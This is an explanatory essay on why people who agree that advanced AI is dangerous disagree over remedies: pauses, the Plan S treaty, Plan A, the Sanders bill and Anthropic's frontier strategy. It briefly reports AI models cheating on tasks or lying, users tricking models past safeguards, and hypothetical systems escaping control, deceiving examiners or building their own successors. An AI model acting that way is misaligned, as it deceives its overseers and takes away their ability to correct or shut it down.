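# Agreeing that AI is dangerous and disagreeing about what to do

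## The danger, the proposed remedies and the question

Many of the people who build, study and regulate artificial intelligence (AI) accept that its most capable forms could cause a catastrophe, but they disagree about what to do. Some want to halt development, some want careful companies to lead it, some want governments to license it, and others would publish the models for everyone to use. This section distinguishes a hazard, which is the danger itself, from a remedy, which is a proposed course of action to reduce the danger. For example, people in a town can agree that their river will flood but disagree about whether to build a levee or move the houses.

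The danger is that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, through either loss of control or misuse. People lose control of an AI system when it pursues aims that nobody intended and they can no longer correct it or shut it down. Catastrophic misuse happens when people deliberately use AI to cause large-scale harm, such as by making a biological weapon. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, discusses both dangers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and argues that their size depends on the choices developers and governments make.

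A few terms recur in the debate. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers intend. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, and frontier companies are the companies that build them. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A developer that releases a model with open weights publishes those numbers so that anyone can download, run and change the model.

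### The fire-alarm argument

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on AI risk, tried to explain why people who see signs of danger from AI do so little about them. He started from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled out a questionnaire in a small room while smoke came in through a vent. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three students sat together, five of the eight groups never reported it, even once it was thick enough to make them cough. When a student sat with two actors told to look unconcerned, only 10% reported it.

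Yudkowsky attributes this to pluralistic ignorance. Everyone in the room is uneasy but hides it to avoid looking foolish, and takes the others' calm faces as a sign that nothing is wrong. *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited* reports a similar effect outside the psychology laboratory, citing studies of a cinema evacuation which showed that people who stayed put could keep others from leaving.

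In Yudkowsky's account, a fire alarm gets people to leave mainly by creating common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Once the bell rings, each person knows that the others have heard it and that nobody will lose face by walking out. Most alarms ring when there is no fire, so Yudkowsky reckons that a bell is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door, yet people who sit still for the smoke will get up for the bell.

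Yudkowsky claims that there will be no indisputable sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is close until somebody has already built it. AGI is roughly a system that can match people across the whole range of intellectual work. Even inventors misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before he and his brother flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. Milestones don't settle the matter either, because onlookers can always conclude that the task was easier than it looked. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers mostly learned that a machine can play superb chess without general intelligence. People who wait for an indisputable sign will therefore wait until it is too late to help.

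Embarrassment was a plausible reason for silence in 2017, but in July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public warning that AI capabilities could soon outrun people's ability to understand or control them. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that the world may need ways to coordinate. Fear of looking foolish therefore explains less of the present inaction than it once did. The statement does not refute Yudkowsky's argument, however, because he had allowed that the taboo might lift shortly before the end.

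### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely course of AI, agreed that people react more slowly to danger when they are with others. But she objected that fire alarms do not fix this, even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, adding an alarm did not change the result. The lone participant jumped up, while those sitting among calm actors stayed in their chairs.

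Evidence from evacuation drills points the same way, with some qualification. *Time Delay to Start Evacuating Upon Hearing a Fire Alarm* (Proulx, 1994) reports on filmed drills in four apartment buildings, where residents set out anywhere from 30 seconds to more than 24 minutes after the alarm began. Most of those who heard it left after about two and a half minutes, so they did respond, but slowly for a signal that is supposed to end all hesitation. Residents knew from a memo that a drill would take place that week, which may have made some of them readier to leave and others less inclined to hurry.

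Common knowledge is also logically fragile, because a single doubt about what others think is enough to break it. Everyone has seen people ignore an alarm, so a person who hears one cannot be sure that the others think it is time to leave, let alone that they are sure of each other.

Grace thinks alarms work in several more ordinary ways. They wake people who are asleep. They let a nervous person cite the alarm, rather than their own judgement, as the reason for getting up to look around. In schools and dormitories they carry the management's authority, and anyone who stays inside will have to argue with the staff. The engineering literature gives some support to the point about authority. Kuligowski's (2009) research review, *The Process of Human Behavior in Fires*, found that people are more likely to conclude that a fire is real when the warning comes from an official source, and less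 likely when they have sat through many false alarms.

Embarrassment may not be the main reason people stay in their seats. Students who ignored the smoke told Latané and Darley they had decided it was not from a fire. They took it for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two suggested it was a truth gas to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. In an earlier study by the same psychologists, people who overheard a seizure were slower to help if they thought others could hear it too, even though those others could not see what they did. Grace does not treat this evidence as decisive, because someone afraid of looking scared might well convince himself that the smoke was steam.

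On this view, concern about a danger usually grows gradually, as when one person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another sniffs and frowns, and a third goes to look. Grace gives the example of recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another. A few scientists worried about certain experiments, and their concern led to the Asilomar conference of 1975, even though colleagues resisted them to the end and no single event had made the danger undeniable.

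Grace has the better account of how alarms work. Yudkowsky's observation that people take their cue from one another still holds, as does the advice they both give to correct for that habit instead of waiting for permission. But both mainly explain how people come to treat a danger as real, and they say little about what happens when people accept the danger but can't agree on what to do about it.

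### Where the comparison with a fire breaks down

Everyone in a burning building knows to leave by the exit, a remedy someone settled on long before the fire. In the apartment blocks that Proulx studied, residents had printed instructions to leave or move to a place of refuge, so the alarm only had to start an existing plan.

Telling people what to do can speed up an evacuation when they are unsure. In an unannounced drill at an underground railway station, evacuation took up to nine minutes with an alarm alone and one to seven minutes when staff, recorded messages or displays gave further information, according to *Evacuation behaviors and emergency communications*. Groups of friends or relatives take longer to start moving because they want to stay together and must first agree on a direction. *Disentangling the Impact of Social Groups on Response Times and Movement Dynamics* adds that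 such groups may also choose a better route, since they can pool what each member knows.

Kuligowski makes the same distinction in general terms. People in a fire first interpret what is happening and only then decide what to do. Few of the studies she reviewed could connect a particular interpretation with a particular decision, so we cannot tell where someone will run just from knowing that they believe there is a fire.

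Yudkowsky asks readers who feel too uncertain to act to imagine that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years, that everyone on Earth believes this, and that everyone thinks it right to respond with some policy P. If that world feels very different from the real one, he says, then uncertainty about dates was never what held them back. This is a good test, but it assumes agreement on both the forecast and the policy. If everyone shared the forecast but half of them thought P would make things worse, readers might well hesitate again, for reasons that have nothing to do with shame.

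Grace comes close to this point in a remark about Hiroshima. The bombing showed the whole world the power of atomic weapons in one day, but, she says, "it's not clear what evacuating looks like". She finds it hard to imagine evidence that would bring everyone to the same course of action. An authority can get around this problem by telling people what to do, but no one has that authority over AI development worldwide.

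*Which side of the AI safety community are you in* (Tegmark, 2025) divides people who worry about AI into those who want to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) safely before others do, and those who do not want anyone to race towards it. Members of both camps, including the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, offered the heads of the American frontier companies a 2025 statement supporting one, but none of them signed it.

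### Five remedies

The main proposals fall under five headings. Each has several versions, and the table gives the simplest.

| Remedy | What it would do | Who would have to act | Which remedy it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Halt the development of more capable AI, for a fixed time or until developers meet stated conditions | Governments of the leading AI countries, and the frontier companies | Safety-focused companies at the frontier, which have to keep building to stay there |
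| Safety-focused companies at the frontier | Put careful developers in the lead, so that they can set standards and draw rivals after them | The companies, with their staff and investors | A pause, which would stop them along with everyone else |
| Licensing | Require a public authority's permission before a company trains or releases a powerful model | Legislatures and a regulator | Open weights, because nobody can recall a model after publication |
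| Open weights | Let outsiders study and improve models, and keep a few companies from controlling the technology | Developers that publish, and governments that let them | Licensing, which could forbid publication |
| Limits on compute and on the pace of AI research | Slow the frontier by restricting chips, or by restricting the use of AI to build better AI | Governments, chip makers and frontier companies | Open weights, because people can go on improving a published model out of the regulator's sight |

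Supporters of one remedy may see another as part of the danger. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic describes its existence as a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. Amodei rejects a pause as both infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are large, and safe development is possible. He wants to pace AI instead, slowing it without stopping it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic is leading people further into danger. He sees its bet as a second race, in which the company has to chase superintelligence to lead by example, its rivals then do the same, and the example itself is "still woefully inadequate".

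But the camps overlap, and a person can prefer different remedies depending on whether the world cooperates or rushes ahead. Mowshowitz supports three bills that Amodei also backs, and agrees with him that any federal law should leave American states largely free to regulate frontier AI more strictly. The reply *Plan 1 and Plan 2* argues that dividing people into two camps is counterproductive. One commenter on Tegmark's post was annoyed that it left no place for his position. He wanted to try for global coordination and fund safety work in case that failed, and he did not expect a relatively responsible developer to stop alone.

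People also disagree about how much of a remedy they need to agree on before they can act. Tegmark deliberately left the terms of the 2025 statement loose, expecting experts and legislators to settle the wording once there was political will for a ban. A commenter who works at OpenAI refused to sign because the terms were loose. He argued that there is no agreed definition of superintelligence and that a prohibition would drive the work into secrecy, which he considers terrible for safety.

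Disagreement over remedies may be what is stalling action on the dangers of AI. People who would each accept almost any plan over none might still hold out for their own, a pattern that game theorists have modelled. Competition could also be the obstacle. *Pacing the Frontier* says that it puts every company and country under pressure not to slow down alone, and this pressure could block even a remedy that everyone liked. If disagreement is the obstacle, governments and companies should act on the steps that all camps support and stall on the ones that divide them, whereas competition should delay or prevent even the steps with universal support. The question is whether action stalls when people agree that AI is dangerous but disagree about what to do.

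## The case for stopping or pausing AI development

People who want to halt AI development argue that nobody knows how to align a superintelligent AI, that finding out may take decades, and that the first serious mistake could be permanent. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make this case and draft a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.

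They are pessimistic partly because of how developers build AI models. An automated process adjusts billions of weights until the model performs well, without engineers writing its behaviour line by line. Afterwards, nobody can say with confidence why the model made a given choice, or directly give it a particular goal. Developers already struggle with easier problems than aligning a superintelligence. Users can trick models into giving answers the developer tried to prevent, and models sometimes cheat on their tasks or lie. Harder problems will probably appear only in much more capable systems, where a failure may leave nobody able to try again.

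AI companies hope to hand much of the alignment work to AI. Scher and colleagues reply that an early system may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while a stronger one would be more dangerous to build. They add that people would need to get honest work from the AI before they knew how to make it honest. They concede that the plan might succeed if developers were far more cautious than they are today.

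They admit they offer intuitions about the difficulty of alignment rather than a full defence, so they also argue from a lower estimate of the danger. Many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%, and the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

But a 10% risk is a reason to stop only if stopping is safer. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023), guesses that AI has a 20% chance of destroying the world, and that a world without AI has at least a 50% chance of death or severe decline within a century, most likely from engineered diseases. Suppose the risk without AI is 50%, spread evenly across the century, and that safe AI would remove it. A ten-year pause then carries about a 7% chance of disaster, so it is worth having if it cuts the risk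 from AI from 20% to below about 14%. A pause longer than about 32 years would not be worth having even if it made AI perfectly safe. Alexander expects the other dangers to take a few generations to become critical, which would make the early years of a pause less dangerous and allow a longer pause to be worthwhile. Someone who shares these guesses could support a pause of ten years and oppose one of fifty.

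### Versions of a pause

Alexander was summarising a 2023 online debate. The participants all thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause was, whether it could work and whether it would help.

The simplest kind of pause has a fixed length. An open letter in March 2023 asked for six months. Many of the debaters had signed it, but the debate's organisers found nobody to defend that request. Most people thought companies would need six months to prepare their next large model anyway. A short halt to one activity may change very little. In late 2026, Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by six weeks but carried on with its research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thought the model behind the estimate gave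 a slightly low figure.

In a surgical pause, the leading developer stops just before AI becomes dangerous and resumes shortly before its rivals would catch up. Researchers get their extra months when they have the most advanced models to study, and the leader can act without anyone else's consent. But the leader has to know how close the danger is and how far behind its rivals are, and it needs a long lead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, which is far too short if alignment takes many years.

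A pause can also be tied to a specific capability. Developers or regulators agree in advance to test whether a model can, for example, break into computers or spread copies of itself, and development stops if a model can do so before safeguards are ready. Scher and colleagues object that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear. If developers discover it only after training, governments have to control how people use the finished model as well as which models developers train next.

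An indefinite ban lasts until people have solved the problem. In the 2023 debate, it appealed to those who expected a superintelligent AI to deceive its examiners or to be dangerous even inside a test laboratory. Matthew Barnett, another participant, worried that such a ban might never end, and pointed to temporary moratoria that had become permanent, including the one on above-ground nuclear tests.

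David Manheim, who favoured a pause until governments had set up a regulator, thought that many opponents were attacking something supporters of a pause did not propose. He also concluded that the two sides differed mostly in their predictions and much less in their values. People who expected alignment to go well opposed a pause, while most of the pessimists seemed willing to accept evidence that a particular system was safe. If he is right, better evidence about alignment could narrow the disagreement, provided it arrives before the decision has to be made.

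### The draft treaty, or Plan S

Scher and colleagues drafted the articles of a treaty that would impose an indefinite ban. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, calls it Plan S. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every state. At first they would be the only members of its executive council, each with a veto.

Members would promise not to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft favors, in principle, basing the detailed rules on what a model can do, but nobody can predict that before training it, so the rules limit the number of arithmetic operations that go into training.

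| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Anyone may train the model without approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the training, which may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ spent on further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned, with the same exceptions |

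The treaty's limit on training is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as many operations to train as the treaty would allow. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not build larger general-purpose ones.

To enforce the ceiling, governments would have 120 days to find every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and bring it under monitoring. A set of 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own one. At a realistic speed, each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 16 of them would need about a week to reach the 10²² threshold and two years to reach the 10²⁴ threshold. A hidden cluster of that size could therefore train a small model, but it would take a long time to break the ban.

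Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards. This is feasible because the industry has few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. At the monitored sites, inspectors would install cameras, measure power use, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the owners had described it truthfully. Owners would have to switch off any chips the inspectors could not verify.

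The treaty would also restrict research, which the proposal presents as regrettable but necessary. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. Members would therefore restrict work on more efficient training, on training spread across many small sites and on better AI chips. Inspectors could interview researchers and track where they worked. The proposal estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 of them. Members would also offer asylum to whistleblowers.

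A state that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. If it tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and visa bans or appeal to the United Nations Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage its data centres or attack them with military force, and the other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. A member that cheated would face the same measures. One that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters. The proposal does not claim that these penalties always work, and cites North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

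The draft is weakest on how its two most powerful members, the United States and China, would check on each other. The whole council must consent to a surprise inspection, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory, and the other would have to rely on its intelligence services.

The draft also relies on the authors' judgment in August 2025 that existing models could not do much to speed up AI research. Once models can, inspectors must watch what people do with them, which is much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one. Lifland quotes a passage showing that by November 2026, Amodei thought AI might soon be able to build its own successors without human help. A treaty signed now would therefore need stricter controls on existing models than the authors planned.

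They accept that governments do not yet want such a treaty and suggest reaching it in stages, starting with joint declarations and information sharing. They would lift the ban only after researchers had spent years successfully solving alignment problems and experts agreed that the methods worked.

### Plan A, Plan B and the order of preference

The AI Futures Project would also start with a pause, but its own plan is to build superintelligence sooner than Plan S would allow. In December 2026, Lifland, one of its researchers, argued that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. It should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, along the lines of either Plan S or the project's own Plan A. It should resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race.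 It would then follow Plan B, which is to go as slowly as it can without losing to China, while trying to slow China down as well.

Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how long it would take to make the risk very small. He reads Amodei as thinking that a slowdown within the United States could probably achieve this. Lifland thinks it would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, and so requires a deal.

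AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents Plan A as a story about governments that make good choices. Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, summarises it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the story, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips and track down existing ones, which they move into data centres that each side can audit. From the early 2030s they let companies train more capable models under a shared ceiling, which both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as capable as the most brilliant humans, keep them under heavy guard and set them to work on alignment. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without the deal.

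The project has several reasons for not waiting longer. Arms control agreements tend to break down. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The project estimates that even a careful search would find only about 98.5% of existing chips, and a country that hid the rest could use them to build a dangerous system in somewhat more than a decade. Training also keeps getting cheaper, and eventually too many people could do it for any treaty to hold.

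Some people who admire the scenario would still go slower. One contributor, who had worked on it for months, preferred either a version of Plan S that gained more than 25 years or tight limits on the supply of chips, which he thought might gain 15 to 30. Another commenter wanted to make it a crime to pass on new research findings, and argued that one efficient algorithm could defeat any control on large data centres. A member of the project answered that such restrictions would damage public discussion of the risks, but also said Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". Both sides want a treaty with China, but they disagree about how long it could last and what people would do with the extra time.

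### The superintelligence statement and the Sanders bill

The one-sentence statement that Tegmark offered to the heads of the American companies in October 2025 calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The ban would have no set end date. It would last until most scientists agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported going ahead.

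The statement has no legal force, but more than 50,000 people had signed it by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. They included five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists in history, religious leaders and political figures from the left and the right. The organisers' own poll found 64% of people in favour and 5% content with the status quo, according to Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. A campaign's own poll deserves some caution, and agreeing with one sentence is easier than accepting inspectors and limits on research.

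Senator Bernie Sanders has tried to turn the idea into law. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a moratorium on AI data centres, which his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* described as a pause in AI development. On 3 September he announced a bill to ban superintelligence, and he and Representative Greg Casar unveiled it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

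The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Developers would then need a form of license, the department's approval, to release an advanced system. People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, adds that the United States would seek agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere. It presents the bill as a way to hold Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to their own promises to stop if their technology outran their safeguards.

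The bill defines superintelligence much more broadly than Plan S does. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, includes any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read literally, this might cover models that companies already sell. It would almost certainly cover the human-level systems that Plan A relies on for alignment research, so a supporter of Plan A could have good reason to oppose the permanent ban while welcoming the pause.

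Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

### A later jump, and a pause that binds only the careful

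Opponents fear that a pause would lead to a sudden jump in AI capability when it ended. If developers stop training large models while factories go on making better chips, the first company to resume can make a much bigger advance than it could have made before. Researchers call this an overhang, and new algorithms can build up in the same way. Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, argues that a pause could therefore increase the risk of catastrophic misalignment. She attributes almost all of that risk to sudden jumps in capability, because people learn less from each system when the next one is far more powerful.

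The objection is strong against a pause that stops only large training runs. Plan S would also restrict research and could cap yearly chip output, but it would let chip factories keep running so that people could go on using existing models. If the treaty collapsed after ten years, states might well hold more chips by then than when they signed it. Plan A tries to avoid a jump by raising the ceiling gradually. Nobody knows how large the jump would be, since the industry has never stopped and restarted.

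A pause may also restrain careful developers but not reckless ones, because companies that worry about safety are the most likely to obey, and their rivals can use the time to catch up. Belrose expected the least cautious researchers to move to countries without a pause, or to work remotely for laboratories there. Scher and colleagues agree that a halt must eventually cover every country. The AI Futures Project still wants the United States to pause first, giving up part of its lead to improve the chances of a deal. This is a gamble on how China would respond, which supporters of rival remedies disagree about.

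In *We're Not Ready*, Holden Karnofsky (2023) saw merit in both objections. Karnofsky, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI between 10% and 90%. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, the world would stop improving general AI, building the hardware for it and working on better algorithms. But he doubted that campaigning for this would achieve it, and thought it might instead lead to a partial pause, with a ban in only some countries, or a ban on large training runs that let chips and algorithms keep improving.

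Karnofsky thought a partial pause, in the form of an American law against training models beyond the current frontier, would probably be good. He thought this even if enforcement was weak and no other country joined, because the law would show other countries how seriously the United States took the threat. But he thought a pause by executive order would be bad if the next president was likely to cancel it. He held both views with little confidence.

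As a compromise, Karnofsky supported company policies that commit a developer to pause if its models become dangerous before its safeguards are ready. People who think the danger is distant or small can accept such a condition, so it might attract a much larger coalition than an immediate halt. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Some readers wondered how much this had influenced his conclusion.

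In the same year, Connor Leahy, who then ran the AI company Conjecture, and his co-author Gabe attacked this kind of compromise. They said that many people in AI safety had told them privately that development ought to stop, but asked in public only for what seemed feasible. They argued that this gave politicians the impression that few experts wanted a halt and that there was an acceptable way to continue, which made a halt even less feasible. Leahy and Gabe called the practice lying and urged people to state their real view, whatever the consequences for themselves.

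Leahy and Gabe are right that if each person keeps quiet because a halt looks hopeless, it will look hopeless even when most of them want it. But as one commenter replied, somebody who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15, provided they don't hide their preference. Karnofsky met that standard by publishing his preference for a halt alongside his support for the compromise. Another commenter warned that Leahy and Gabe's rule could lead people to accuse those who simply disagree with them of secret dishonesty.

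Later events suggest that silence was only part of the problem. By September 2026, some employees of the leading companies were publicly endorsing a bill to pause AI, but the bill still had little chance of passing. Amodei openly opposes a pause, so more candour would not bring him into the coalition that Leahy and Gabe wanted to build.

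## The case for safety-focused companies at the frontier

Anthropic is betting that others will build powerful AI regardless of what it does. If so, a careful company that stays out only gives up its influence over how AI is developed. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic as a middle way between leaving the technology to others and building it recklessly. The company tries to show that a developer can be careful and still make money, which would give its rivals a reason to compete on safety too.

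### The Race to the Top

Amodei calls this strategy the Race to the Top. A careful company builds frontier models and develops ways to shape their behaviour and prevent misuse. It publishes these methods, so rivals can adopt them without inventing their own. Its good practices attract talented people, which encourages other companies to match them. It also publishes detailed analyses of the risks, which help the public oversee the industry. If all this works, AI becomes safer at every company, including those that would never have taken these steps first.

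Amodei's main example comes from recruiting. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and many joined because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand because no one directs it, which leads people to underestimate it.

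The example names no practice and no company, so outsiders cannot check it. Mowshowitz likes the idea but notes that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite X because they think the company wants to hear it. Rivals would then overestimate how much X matters to recruits, though he thinks the effects are usually good. A bigger limitation is that a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it properly. Recruits can see whether a company publishes safety research, but they can't easily see how well it guards its models, so competition for staff should improve the visible practices most.

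Amodei concedes there is "a real tension" in the strategy. A leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this, though he thinks its record supports the strategy overall. He also says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### What Anthropic did in 2026

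By September 2026, Amodei thought that careful development was no longer enough, because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and safety work needed time to catch up. In his November essay, he proposed laws to slow frontier AI development and listed steps that Anthropic had taken on its own.

The best-known example is Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from vast quantities of data. It will start in January 2027 instead of November 2026, or later if the company is unhappy with its progress on safety. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the delay is mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

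Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical employees indefinitely from the teams that build and run its models to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, are now following them. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, according to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, so the two moves together involve perhaps 3% of its workforce, though a larger share of the people who build models.

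Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. It limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

Finally, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei considers this a small first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human guidance. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

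Investors did not seem to mind the cost of these measures. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, and they rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The rise fits Amodei's claim that a company can be careful and still prosper, but it also makes the delay weaker evidence that Anthropic will accept a real loss for safety. One day's trading in a newly listed company proves little either way, especially after a weekend of rumours that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption.

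### Why a six-week delay may gain only days

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The AI Futures Project's estimate is much less favorable, at two or three days. By that estimate, every two or three weeks of delay gains the world about one day.

The main reason, as Lifland says, is that Anthropic has not stopped its research and development. Pretraining is only one way AI improves. During the six weeks, researchers can train existing models further and look for better algorithms, with help from those models. Computers reserved for pretraining can do other work. When pretraining starts in January, the company can use what its researchers have learned and so recover much of the lost time.

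One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was really a pause, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the time on their later training anyway. Another replied that faking a pause so publicly would be outrageous and that an insider would expose it. Anthropic now gives outside evaluators, including the research group METR, roughly the same access as an employee, so they may be able to check whether the pause is real.

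The 14-day wait, which Anthropic has only promised to try, could achieve more than the pretraining delay, even though it is shorter. Lifland estimates that if the wait applied throughout the period when AI was speeding up its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. This is probably because the wait would apply to each new model, and each model helps build the next, whereas the pretraining delay happens once.

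If Lifland is right, the pretraining delay also sets Anthropic back less than Amodei suggests. It would shorten the company's technical lead by only two or three days, whatever its effect on product launches. Amodei can fairly reply that gaining time was not the main purpose. Better security could stop a rival or a criminal from stealing the model, and Lifland's figure does not include that benefit.

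### Critics inside and outside the company

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and left the industry. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then, from earlier that year, at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood it well but were racing to get there first because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

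According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), Coxon considered Anthropic's efforts genuine but believed that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of what the departing researcher said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on course to get one, though he thought the risk from current models was low. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and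 fear of less responsible competitors.

Coxon's career shows both how a reputation for caution helps a company recruit and the main drawback of recruiting this way. Anthropic's reputation helped it attract him as a researcher from OpenAI, as the Race to the Top predicts. But he worked on pretraining, so that reputation also helped Anthropic build more capable models. The strategy depends on this, since a company without excellent engineers would soon fall behind. He then left because the company was going too fast, so a company that attracts staff with its caution can also lose them if they come to doubt it.

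Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is running two races at once, and he cites a concession by Amodei in support. Amodei says that the Race to the Top still works, though less strongly, for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, Anthropic could influence its rivals from second place and do less to speed them up. Amodei would have to answer that the extra influence from leading is worth speeding rivals up more, and he doesn't estimate either effect.

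Mowshowitz also argues that the strategy makes sense only if good management and moderate caution can reduce the danger to an acceptable level. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But someone who expects superintelligence to defeat such safeguards, as Scher and colleagues do, will not be much reassured if the whole industry adopts them.

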